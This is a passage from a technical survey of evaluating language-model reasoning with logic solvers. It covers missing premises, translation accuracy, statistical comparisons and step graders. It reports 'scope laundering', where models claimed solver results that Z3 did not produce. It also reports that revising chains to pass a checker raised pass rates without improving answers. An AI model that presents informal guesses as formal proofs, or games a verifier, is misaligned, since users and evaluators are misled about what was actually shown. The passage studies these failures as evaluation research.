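Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical run on the fox problem, using only the solver. The model first proposes that if the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun. It then proposes that if the fox reflects the sun, it does not absorb the sun, and finally that if the fox is white and does not absorb the sun, then white does not absorb the sun. With these rules, the solver can prove that the claim is false.

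The solver does little of the reasoning here. ARGOS builds each rule on facts the solver has already proved, so accepting a rule always adds its conclusion as a new fact. The model chose these conclusions, and the third conclusion is a shaky generalisation from one fox to the colour white.

ARGOS's prompts for generating and scoring rules leave out the claim. This is a useful precaution because a model that knows the claim can write premises to suit it. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, had DeepSeek v3.2 do this deliberately. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated part, such as "the forecast is rain, so take an umbrella". For each premise and claim, the model wrote one chain of statements leading to the claim and another leading away from it. So an added premise that completes a proof supports the claim only to the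 extent that there is reason to believe the premise. The drawback of leaving out the claim is that nothing guides the model towards the premise the proof needs.

### What the added premises contributed

The researchers tested ARGOS on six sets of true-or-false questions. For FOLIO, annotators replaced phrases with equivalents, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that a proof needed a rule connecting the two phrases. For PrOntoQA the researchers deleted rules at random, and for CLUTRR they withheld the rules of kinship. CosmosQA and QUAIL test reading comprehension, and in e-SNLI the task is to judge whether a short premise supports or contradicts a conclusion.

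For each model, the table gives the percentage accuracy of a majority vote over 20 chains of thought, followed by that of ARGOS, which used 18.4 chains per problem on average.

| Test set | SatLM | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 43 | 66 → 70 | 71 → 81 | 77 → 80 |
| CLUTRR | 50 | 59 → 78 | 69 → 76 | 69 → 78 |
| PrOntoQA | 50 | 97 → 98 | 95 → 97 | 93 → 97 |
| CosmosQA | 35 | 84 → 84 | 81 → 83 | 90 → 90 |
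| e-SNLI | 49 | 97 → 95 | 96 → 96 | 99 → 98 |
| QUAIL | 53 | 70 → 82 | 68 → 82 | 75 → 80 |

SatLM has one column because its scores were identical for all three models. The researchers supplied the formalizations, either official ones or translations by Claude Opus 4 with failed translations removed, so the model being tested contributed nothing to the result. They also supplied these formalizations to ARGOS, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model parses. When the researchers left the failed translations in, the scores of Llama 3 8B with ARGOS fell from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on QUAIL.

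ARGOS helped most on CLUTRR and QUAIL and made almost no difference on CosmosQA and e-SNLI, where voting already did well. The FOLIO set has only 108 problems, so the 3-point gain for Llama 3 70B is about three questions. The models tested are also old, and closed models were ruled out because ARGOS needs the model's token probabilities.

Removing the voting step shows how much the solver could do with the added premises. Without voting, Llama 3 8B scored 72% on CLUTRR, still above the 69% for voting alone. On FOLIO, its score fell from 81% to 59%, below the 71% for voting alone. The full system's FOLIO score therefore largely reflects the model's direct reasoning after it had written extra premises.

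This division of labour helps evaluators see part of the model's contribution, because they can check whether each premise the model supplied is true and whether the proof needed it. On CLUTRR, where the correct kinship rules are known, the researchers found that the added rules never changed the logically correct answer. With Llama 3 8B, the rules introduced at least one new fact that mattered to the proof in 65% of the questions.

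The results on FOLIO were more mixed. The researchers reviewed 50 rules proposed by Llama 3 8B and found that the model's relevance judgments were right 91% of the time, but its plausibility judgments only 76%. The plausibility test was also lenient, since for most of the test sets it checked only whether a rule "seems contradictory". "If Rina is a student, she likes coffee" is not contradictory, but it is a poor premise for a proof.

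The written premises explain the answer fully only when the solver finishes the problem. If voting finishes it, the chains of thought may contain further assumptions that ARGOS never recorded. On CLUTRR with Llama 3 70B, ARGOS corrected 112 wrong answers from voting but also made 35 right ones wrong. Since the added rules did not corrupt the logic, the model probably made these errors while reasoning in words.

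### When people would supply different premises

Cotnareanu and colleagues prove that when a problem has missing premises, different commonsense additions can't lead to opposite conclusions if all of commonsense is consistent with the text. Suppose one set of commonsense premises proved the claim and another proved its negation. Adding both sets to the text would then produce a contradiction, which the consistency condition rules out.

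The condition is that there is a single body of common sense and that the text never conflicts with it. One of the listed failures violates this condition. Its premises are that no cats are dogs and that Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, and the question is whether Fido is a husky. When prompted without context, the model outputs that Fido is a dog, because Fido is a typical name for a dog.

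People also disagree with each other. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, give the example of a birthday invitation that doesn't mention gifts. Should a guest bring one? One person may assume that guests always do, and another that a host who wanted gifts would have said so. Both can reason perfectly and reach opposite answers. Their method, PACS, therefore drops the assumption of a shared commonsense and defines the right answer as the one most people would reach:

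AP(S, c) = the share of people whose beliefs, added to the text S, prove the claim c

The claim counts as true if this share is above one half. PACS estimates the share by sampling. At each step, the model proposes several thoughts and translates them into logic. A solver counts how many combinations of true and false values remain possible, and PACS continues from the thoughts that narrow the problem down most. It saves every path that reaches a final answer, even contradictory ones, and takes a majority vote.

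| Method and model | FOLIO | CosmosQA | QUAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, Llama 3 8B | 71% | 80% | 70% |
| ARGOS, Llama 3 8B | 78% | 82% | 73% |
| PACS, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Voting, Llama 3.3 70B | 77% | 90% | 75% |
| ARGOS, Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| PACS, Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 91% | 84% |

PACS with the 70B model also beat voting with GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, which scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL. The comparison with ARGOS is less clear because its 78% and 73% with the 8B model are earlier scores that include failed translations. Without the failed translations, ARGOS's 82% on QUAIL would be slightly ahead of PACS. But PACS had to translate its own steps, so ARGOS's lower scores may be the fairer comparison.

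These scores test the theory behind the method only indirectly. Each question has one official answer, so high accuracy doesn't show that the split among the sampled paths resembles the split among people. All the paths come from one language model, so they may reflect a much narrower range of beliefs than the public's.

### Is adding commonsense part of translation?

Some models supply missing premises even without a system like ARGOS to prompt them. Ye and colleagues noticed this in SatLM, both in the earlier problem about chickens and cows and in one from BoardgameQA, a set of logic problems that leave out some background knowledge. A rule in the BoardgameQA problem applies only if something has a primary colour, and the text says that it is red but not that red is a primary colour. The model wrote formulas that let the rule apply. Despite such gaps, SatLM scored 79.4% on BoardgameQA,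 compared with 60.7% for chain of thought.

Researchers disagree about whether such additions belong in a formalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines the task broadly enough to include a background theory, which could state that red is a primary colour. It calls the more common version, which produces only the formula, "raw translation". *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses a much stricter rubric, under which an axiom fails if it renders none of the given sentences, "however true it is in the world". This explicitly covers unstated links between categories, so the line about red could count as an error.

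In one SatLM example, the model must connect "animals" to the chickens and cows. This is part of parsing, because a formalization without that connection misstates the problem. In the other, a formalization can omit the fact about red and still capture everything in the text, so adding that fact is a step of reasoning from knowledge of the world, even if the model does it while translating.

Unstated premises complicate the earlier claim that a pure pipeline measures only parsing. If the text says that a card is red, a model might write that the card has a primary colour. The solver would then receive the result of an inference with no sign that the model had made one. ARGOS would have to write down the rule that red is a primary colour. The answer may be the same, but the separate rule shows an evaluator much more about what the model contributed.

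### Contracts and "scope laundering"

A careful reader of a contract must sometimes avoid making a plausible assumption. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) tested this on ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from real non-disclosure agreements. A model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

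The original labels reflected how people interpret contracts, so the researchers relabelled examples by strict logic. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. In one example, the passage says the recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement to be judged against it is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The new label is neutral, because the passage doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. Even trained annotators found such cases hard. They agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between entailment and neutral.

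The researchers then added examples whose wording supplied a missing assumption, bringing the set to 610. They compared direct classification, a simulated solver and Z3:

| Model | Direct | Simulated solver | Z3 | Invalid Z3 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
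| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The simulated solver was the most accurate on average, at 68.0%, compared with 63.7% for direct classification and 54.1% for Z3. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. But direct classification was more accurate than the simulated solver for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, and without Claude the two methods' averages are almost equal. Z3 scored low partly because some of the code was invalid. GPT-OSS's valid programs were right about 64% of the time, close to its score as a simulated solver.

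Claude's large gain from simulation is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. An accuracy of 74.5% with Z3 implies errors on 25.5% of the examples, but the breakdown by type of error adds up to only 12.0%, and none of the code was invalid. The same breakdown adds up to 19.8% for the simulated solver, so if the breakdown is right, Claude did better with Z3.

The prompt for the simulated solver required the model to classify each statement by running the solver. The models often answered that a statement followed from the contract, or conflicted with it, when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering, because the model presents informal reasoning as the output of a formal procedure. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

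When the model's answer disagrees with Z3's, it may still be right, because the model may have made up for something missing from the formalization, as in the *Walden* example. The problem is that the model presents its answer as something the formulas prove, so a lawyer who trusted it would be relying on a proof that doesn't exist. The opposite failure, in which the model missed an entailment or contradiction that Z3 correctly found, occurred in only 0.7% to 4.4% of cases.

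The solver mostly changed which mistakes the models made. Claude labelled neutral statements as entailments in 20.3% of all examples without the solver, Z3, and in 3.9% with it. DeepSeek made the reverse mistake, labelling entailments as neutral, in 9.8% of examples without Z3 and 21.5% with it. So with the solver, the models relied less on unstated assumptions but missed more conclusions that the text supported.

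### Error or skill

The contract experiment gave the models conflicting instructions about assumptions. The formalization prompt instructed them to write assumptions from the legal context as explicit formulas. The annotation guidelines, which Wang and colleagues also used as the prompt for direct classification, forbid relying on additional legal knowledge or common business practices. For example, if a contract lets a provider terminate the agreement, the statement that the provider must give advance notice is neutral under the guidelines, even if notice is typical.

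In a further condition, the models classified the statements directly, but with the prompt written for formalization. Accuracy fell for all five models, by 3.6 to 15.9 points, and all five more often called a neutral statement an entailment. The prompts differed in other ways, but we would expect these results if asking for assumptions encouraged the models to use them. A companion workshop paper, also called *Know Your Limits*, concludes that the main difficulty is "the absence of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption".

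Instructions can also make a model abstain more often when a problem is missing information. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on such problems, including one that asks for the cost of a 36-minute call but gives the rate only for the time after the sixteenth minute. The model often identified the missing information in its reasoning trace but then made up a value. It correctly declined to answer 47.0% of the unanswerable problems. Adding two sentences that told it to answer if the information sufficed and otherwise abstain raised this to 74.8%, while accuracy on answerable problems stayed at about 90%. The model could already recognise many of these gaps, so the lower score partly reflected how it interpreted the task.

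Training on fully specified problems may make models worse at handling missing premises. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding correct answers to solvable problems. The model's GSM8K score rose from 83.69 to 93.85, but its score for handling missing premises fell from 22.81 to 8.66. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models had more trouble abstaining, relative to answering, than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

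Tong and colleagues' scoring gives 1 point for asking about the missing premise, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for abstaining. An answer that rests on a stated assumption loses 0.3 points, and one that rests on an unstated assumption loses 1 point. By this standard, ARGOS would lose points for doing what its designers intended. But it makes sense to penalise an assumed phone rate, which nobody can work out from general knowledge, and to reward the assumption that white reflects light, which almost everybody knows.

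The labels have to match the standard of entailment the evaluator chooses, and there are at least three. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment, which depends only on logical form, from semantic entailment, which also uses the meanings of words. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" semantically but not formally. A third option is to use the label most people accept, which the paper calls "entailment by democracy". PACS is meant to follow this third standard, and the relabelled contracts are meant to follow something close to the first.

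Scores also depend on which answers a test allows. ARGOS's test questions are all true or false, so a system never loses points for assuming too much when the right answer is "unknown". About half the labels on the contracts are neutral, and assuming too much in those cases is the most common mistake in direct classification. A model that fills every gap with a plausible guess could score well on true-or-false questions and badly on a test with many neutral labels.

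## How to design an evaluation that separates translation from solving

An evaluator should start from the claim that the score is meant to support. Four claims come up often, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Most direct test |
|---|---|
| The model translates well | Compare its formalizations with reference formalizations |
| The model solves formal problems well | Have it solve reference formalizations in text |
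| The model reasons well unaided | Give it the original problems and no tools |
| The system is reliable | Run the whole system as people will use it, and record when it gives no answer |

A reference formalization is one that the evaluator supplies and knows to be correct. The problems should be fully specified, or the scores will also depend on background knowledge.

### Crossing the two stages

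The evaluator can run all four tests on the same problems. Each test pairs a formalization from either the model or the evaluator with either an external or a simulated solver. Direct reasoning is a fifth condition.

Earlier studies covered parts of this design. Ye and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in the contract study, tested direct reasoning and gave the model's own formalizations to both kinds of solver. Neither study had a condition with reference formalizations. Hazra and colleagues gave models correct clauses, but their food puzzles were too easy to translate to test that skill well.

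Here is an invented example with 200 logic puzzles. The answer to each is a complete arrangement, so lucky guesses are very rare. The model formalizes each puzzle once, and both solvers get that same formalization. The simulated solver sees only the formulas, not the English.

| | External solver | Simulated solver |
|---|---|---|
| Model's formalization | 78% | 58% |
| Reference formalization | should be 100% | 70% |

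Direct reasoning scores 74%.

Running the external solver on the reference formalizations checks the experiment itself. If the score is below 100%, some references are wrong or the solver is running out of time.

The 78% score measures how often this model and this solver succeed together, not how well the model solves puzzles by itself. It also suggests that about 78% of the formalizations were good enough to give the answer, because a wrong formalization will rarely produce a complete correct arrangement.

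The 70% score is evidence about planning and execution, since the model did no translating. The 58% score measures how well the model translates the puzzles into formulas and then solves them itself. If the two stages are independent and the model never recovers from a bad formalization, we would expect it to solve about 55% of the puzzles (0.78 × 0.70).

The observed 58% is 3 points higher, but that could easily be chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 7 points for a score of 58% on 200 puzzles.

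The 74% is the best evidence of how well the model reasons unaided. It is 16 points above the 58%, so making this model go through formulas lowers its score, and reporting only the 58% would underestimate its reasoning. A reader also couldn't tell from the 78% alone whether the model can solve anything itself.

### Comparing conditions on the same puzzles

The pipeline got 156 of 200 puzzles right (78%), and direct reasoning got 148 (74%). If the two conditions had used different sets of 200 puzzles, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 8 points either way, too wide to show which was better. Because both conditions used the same puzzles, the evaluator can run a paired test, which uses only the puzzles where one condition succeeded and the other failed.

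Suppose the pipeline solved 9 puzzles that direct reasoning missed, and direct reasoning solved 1 that the pipeline missed. If neither approach were better, each of those ten puzzles would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. A split of 30 to 22 would produce the same four-point difference, but a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. The two overall scores are therefore not enough to judge the difference, and evaluators should publish the results for each puzzle.

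This is McNemar's test. The software library *evalci* (2026) does the exact coin-flip calculation when there are fewer than 25 such puzzles and uses an approximation when there are more.

Comparing four conditions in pairs makes six comparisons, so one of them may look significant by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. In its simulation, where the tests shared data, the chance was about 19%. The evaluator can choose one or two comparisons in advance, or divide the threshold by six, to about 0.8%. The split of 9 to 1 would not meet the stricter threshold.

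Running each condition several times also helps, because a model may solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a coding test with 164 questions and models that score about 50%. The smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points, and a paired comparison can lower this to about 8. Pairing and also averaging over repeated answers can lower it to between 2 and 4.

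Repeated runs cannot replace more puzzles, though. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. Counting five rewordings of one puzzle as five independent questions would cause the same problem.

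### Keeping the conditions comparable

Gains from extra computation can be mistaken for gains from formalization. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) raised a pipeline's accuracy from 65.5% to 74.8% just by taking a vote over five attempts instead of using one. An evaluation should therefore give direct reasoning as many attempts as the pipeline.

The conditions should also have equal token budgets, and evaluators should report the tokens actually spent, since *ReasonLab* (2026) found that at a medium setting, models used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) matched two conditions by running the one without a reasoning trace first, recording its average length, and setting a slightly lower limit for the one with a trace. When the model reached that limit, it was asked for a final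 answer. Cutting a model off may lower its score, so unrestricted scores are worth reporting too.

The simulated solver should have the same access to the original text in every condition. If it can read the English, its score may reflect direct reasoning from that text, as the experiment on predicting Z3's output suggested. Descriptive names can leak some of the same information, because a model may guess what follows from "Mammal(x)" without using the rules. Neutral names like P1 make a cleaner test.

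Guessing matters most on true-or-false questions. If a model gets a share k of them right without guessing and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 78% means k = 56%. Real systems don't guess evenly, since a solver with a missing premise always returns "unknown". Questions with open answers avoid most of this problem. If the test doesn't use them, the evaluator should measure how often wrong formalizations lead to right answers.

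The puzzles should also vary in how much search they need, as Hazra and colleagues' formulas did. If all of them are small, the simulated solver may score nearly 100%, and the experiment will not show where the model's own solving starts to fail.

Fresh puzzles guard against memorised ones, but it can be hard to tell whether a puzzle is fresh. Singh and colleagues kept the problem identifiers in their training and test data separate, then found that 298 of their 950 test items used problem texts that also appeared in training under other identifiers. (In their case, removing these items hardly changed the result.)

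Rewording the problems is also a useful test. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) found that GPT-4 made many more logical errors in its translations when problems were reworded, while syntax errors mostly stayed level. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the sentences in a problem were reworded. On one test set, the model gave different names to two phrasings of the same concept, and the solver rejected the undefined name. A test with only one style of wording could therefore overstate how well a model translates.

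A model can also solve a puzzle before it writes the formalization. If the puzzle's values can be separated from its structure, evaluators can prevent this by hiding the values until run time, as Amonkar and colleagues did with calendars.

Evaluators should state which tools the model could use in each condition. If the model could run Python, its "direct reasoning" score measures the model with an interpreter. Evaluators should also name the external solver and its input language, since changing these can reverse the ranking of two models.

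### Scoring a formalization by its meaning

Researchers often use the solver's answer as a proxy for translation accuracy. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the translation prompt from SymbCoT, ran the translations through external solvers, and reported the share of right answers as translation accuracy. The scores were 96.0% on LogicalDeduction, 73.8% on FOLIO and 43.0% on the law-school puzzles. Some of those right answers probably came from wrong translations, especially on FOLIO, which has only three possible answers.

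Singh and colleagues collected formalizations that models had written and compared them with references. Of the 950 in their main benchmark, 260 produced the same solver verdict as the reference but had a different meaning. The share may differ in other collections, but such mismatches are not rare.

To test for equivalence, they use the solver Z3 to search for a case that satisfies the model's formalization but not the reference, and then for one that satisfies the reference but not the formalization. If neither exists, the two are equivalent.

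A formalization of the slot puzzle that leaves out F ≠ 3 fails, because it allows the order Dana, Eli, Fay, which the reference rules out. If the model writes F = 2 in place of F ≠ 1 and F ≠ 3, the formalization passes, because with three slots these mean the same thing.

This test cannot distinguish a translated puzzle from a solved one when the puzzle has exactly one solution. "D = 1, F = 2, E = 3" is logically equivalent to the whole slot puzzle, since both allow only the order Dana, Fay, Eli. A model could solve the puzzle in its reasoning trace, write down the answer as its formalization, and pass. The 200 puzzles in the example would have the same problem. The evaluator should compare the formalization with the reference clue by clue. "D = 1" is not equivalent to "Dana is before Eli", so the copied answer would fail.

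The test counts any two self-contradictory formalizations as equivalent, so Singh and colleagues checked that every reference had a solution. The names in the two formalizations must also match. If the reference uses Before(x, y) and the model uses Earlier(x, y), the solver treats the predicates as unrelated until someone aligns them.

An equivalence test gives only a yes or no. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) presents a graded score that also shows what kind of mistake the model made. For the sentence "Every car has a black, round wheel", for example, a theorem prover checks whether the model's translation implies weaker statements that it should, such as that every car has a black wheel. It also checks for statements that the translation should not imply, such as that everything, not just every car, has a black, round wheel. A translation that omits "black" implies three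 of the five statements it should and none that it should not, and it scores 0.75.

Measures of textual similarity miss many of these errors. When Suo and Emami changed a formula from "every holding company holds some company" to "every holding company holds every company", one such measure scored the result 0.94, while their own measure scored it 0.67. On 434 real translations that experts had reviewed, their measure averaged 0.80 for correct translations and 0.20 for those with major errors. It gives no score when it cannot align the vocabulary, which is better than counting unfamiliar names as errors.

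References can be faulty or incomplete. The English sentence behind that example is "Holding companies hold several companies", but the expert formula requires only one. A model whose formula correctly required at least two would fail the two-way test. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) argues that a single reference is too rigid, because competent mathematicians formalize the same statement in different ways. It proposes judging a formalization against the range of versions that experts would accept. *FOL-Proof* (2026) also calls comparison with a single reference inherently inaccurate. A single reference is usually good enough for logic puzzles if someone reviews the mismatches, but the evaluator may need several for contracts.

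When there are no reference formalizations, a system can do a round-trip check by translating the formalization back into English, formalizing it again and comparing the two formalizations. In a small human check in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), the annotator found fault with 1 of 14 formalizations that had passed and 3 of 11 that had failed. This is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to rely on. When Singh and colleagues tried back-translation on their own data, it was only slightly better than chance at separating equivalent formalizations from non-equivalent ones.

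A model trained to detect equivalent formalizations ranked an equivalent one above a non-equivalent one 96% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did so 83% of the time on altered FOLIO formalizations and only 64% on another logic dataset. A detector like this could help a working system choose between formalizations, but an evaluation still needs references.

### Coverage and selective accuracy

A system that can decline to answer needs two scores. Coverage is the share of problems it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Multiplying them gives overall accuracy.

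Ye and colleagues report both for SatLM and for program-aided prompting, on the same three test sets as in their comparison of solvers.

| Test set | SatLM: coverage | SatLM: selective accuracy | Programs: coverage | Programs: selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Sys | 90.0% | 77.1% | 95.8% | 45.2% |
| GSM | 93.0% | 77.2% | 98.4% | 73.8% |
| CLUTRR | 76.0% | 89.9% | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On GSM-Sys, SatLM gave no answer to 10% of the problems. Half of those had ambiguous constraints, and the rest had contradictions or errors such as invalid code. An interpreter detects the errors but not the ambiguity or the contradictions.

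SatLM would have kept most of its lead on GSM-Sys even if it had answered every ambiguous or contradictory problem instead of declining, and got them all wrong. Its selective accuracy would still have been about 71%. The solver's warnings also missed most of the bad translations, since 23% of the answers SatLM returned were wrong.

The results on GSM show why overall accuracy is not enough. Programs solved about one percentage point more of the problems than SatLM, but they gave wrong answers to 25.7% of all problems, compared with 21.2% for SatLM. If declining to answer does no harm, SatLM is the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. An accountant would probably prefer SatLM for this reason, though a student checking homework might prefer the programs.

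In the invented example, suppose the pipeline returned an answer for 170 of the 200 puzzles, and 156 of those answers were correct. Its coverage would be 85% and its selective accuracy about 92%. Comparing that 92% with the 74% for direct reasoning would be unfair if the model had to answer every puzzle when reasoning directly. The evaluator should let the model decline puzzles there too, and compare the two methods at similar coverage.

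### Using a solver to grade the model's own steps

The 74% score for direct reasoning does not show where the model went wrong, or whether its right answers came with valid steps. A solver can help by checking the model's reasoning instead of doing it. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a solver to check ordinary chains of thought.

A language model translates each step in the chain into a formula, and Z3 compares it with what the chain has already established. If the step follows, it passes. If it contradicts something, the system flags a contradiction. If it does neither, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the source text or in common sense, and Z3 checks whether the step follows with that premise added. The system labels a step "ungrounded" if it still lacks support, and "untranslatable" if the model cannot put it into logic.

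In one example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the chain is that he is at most 18. Nothing so far establishes this, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. If the step had been "at most 15", Z3 would find it unsupported. Feng and colleagues write that it would have contradicted the premise, but the two are compatible, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18.

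The table shows their results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BioASQ has biomedical questions, and SARA has tax-law questions. The last column is calculated from the other figures they report.

| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

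On ProofWriter, a chain that passed the check was much more likely to have the right answer. On BioASQ, passing made little difference. Most chains there failed, and 80% of those still had the right answer. Some may have reached it through bad reasoning, which the system is supposed to detect, but others may have been sound chains that the system could not translate or support. Someone would have to label the individual steps by hand to tell these cases apart, because both end in the right answer.

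The pass rate is also a poor target because a model can raise it without getting better at the problems. When the researchers showed the model what had failed and let it revise its ProofWriter chains, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share with right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%.

The grader's main weakness is that it also depends on translation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misread a step or invent an unfounded premise, in which case Z3 checks the wrong argument. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) audited 50 steps that had passed a Z3 check in a similar system and judged 46 of the translations faithful. Of the other four, three were stronger than the original claim and one changed its meaning. If 92% of translations are faithful and errors are independent, a ten-step chain will have no translation errors only about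 43% of the time. The audit left out steps that failed the check, so it doesn't show how often a bad translation caused a valid step to fail.

Evaluators who use a grader like this should therefore test it on steps known to be valid or invalid, and report how often it rejects valid steps and how often it accepts invalid ones. Even a perfect grader would show only whether the written steps are valid, not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

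### What the crossed design cannot settle

Supplying formulas changes the task. A model that has read far more English than Z3 code may understand a clue better in English, so the 70% in the example could reflect trouble both reading formulas and solving them. Reference formalizations may also make the problem easier. In the exam-timetable problem, a good reference already contains the insight about clashes, so a model that does well with it may still be unable to set up the problem on its own.

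The scores for the two stages may not multiply, even when the model never recovers from a bad formalization. Suppose half of the 200 puzzles are small and half are large:

| Puzzles | Correct formalization | Solved from the reference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small | 96% | 90% | 86.4% |
| 100 large | 60% | 50% | 30.0% |
| All 200 | 78% | 70% | 58.2% |

The averages for the two stages are the same as before, but the expected score for doing both is now 58%, not 55%. The failures overlap because puzzles that are hard to translate are also hard to solve here. This overlap and chance explain the observed 58% equally well. Reporting results by puzzle size would help to show which is right.

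The model might also have repaired some faulty formalizations, perhaps by guessing a missing constraint. The evaluator can check this on the 44 puzzles that the pipeline got wrong. If the simulated solver got several of them right from the same formulas, the model was compensating for errors in its own translations.

A larger experiment could distinguish between these explanations, but it wouldn't show how the model reasons when it isn't asked to formalize the puzzle. The model in the example solves 74% of the puzzles directly and 58% by way of formulas, so it probably isn't using the two-stage method internally when it answers directly. It may place one person as soon as it reads a clue, then use that placement to interpret the next clue. If so, translation may not be a separate step that can be scored.
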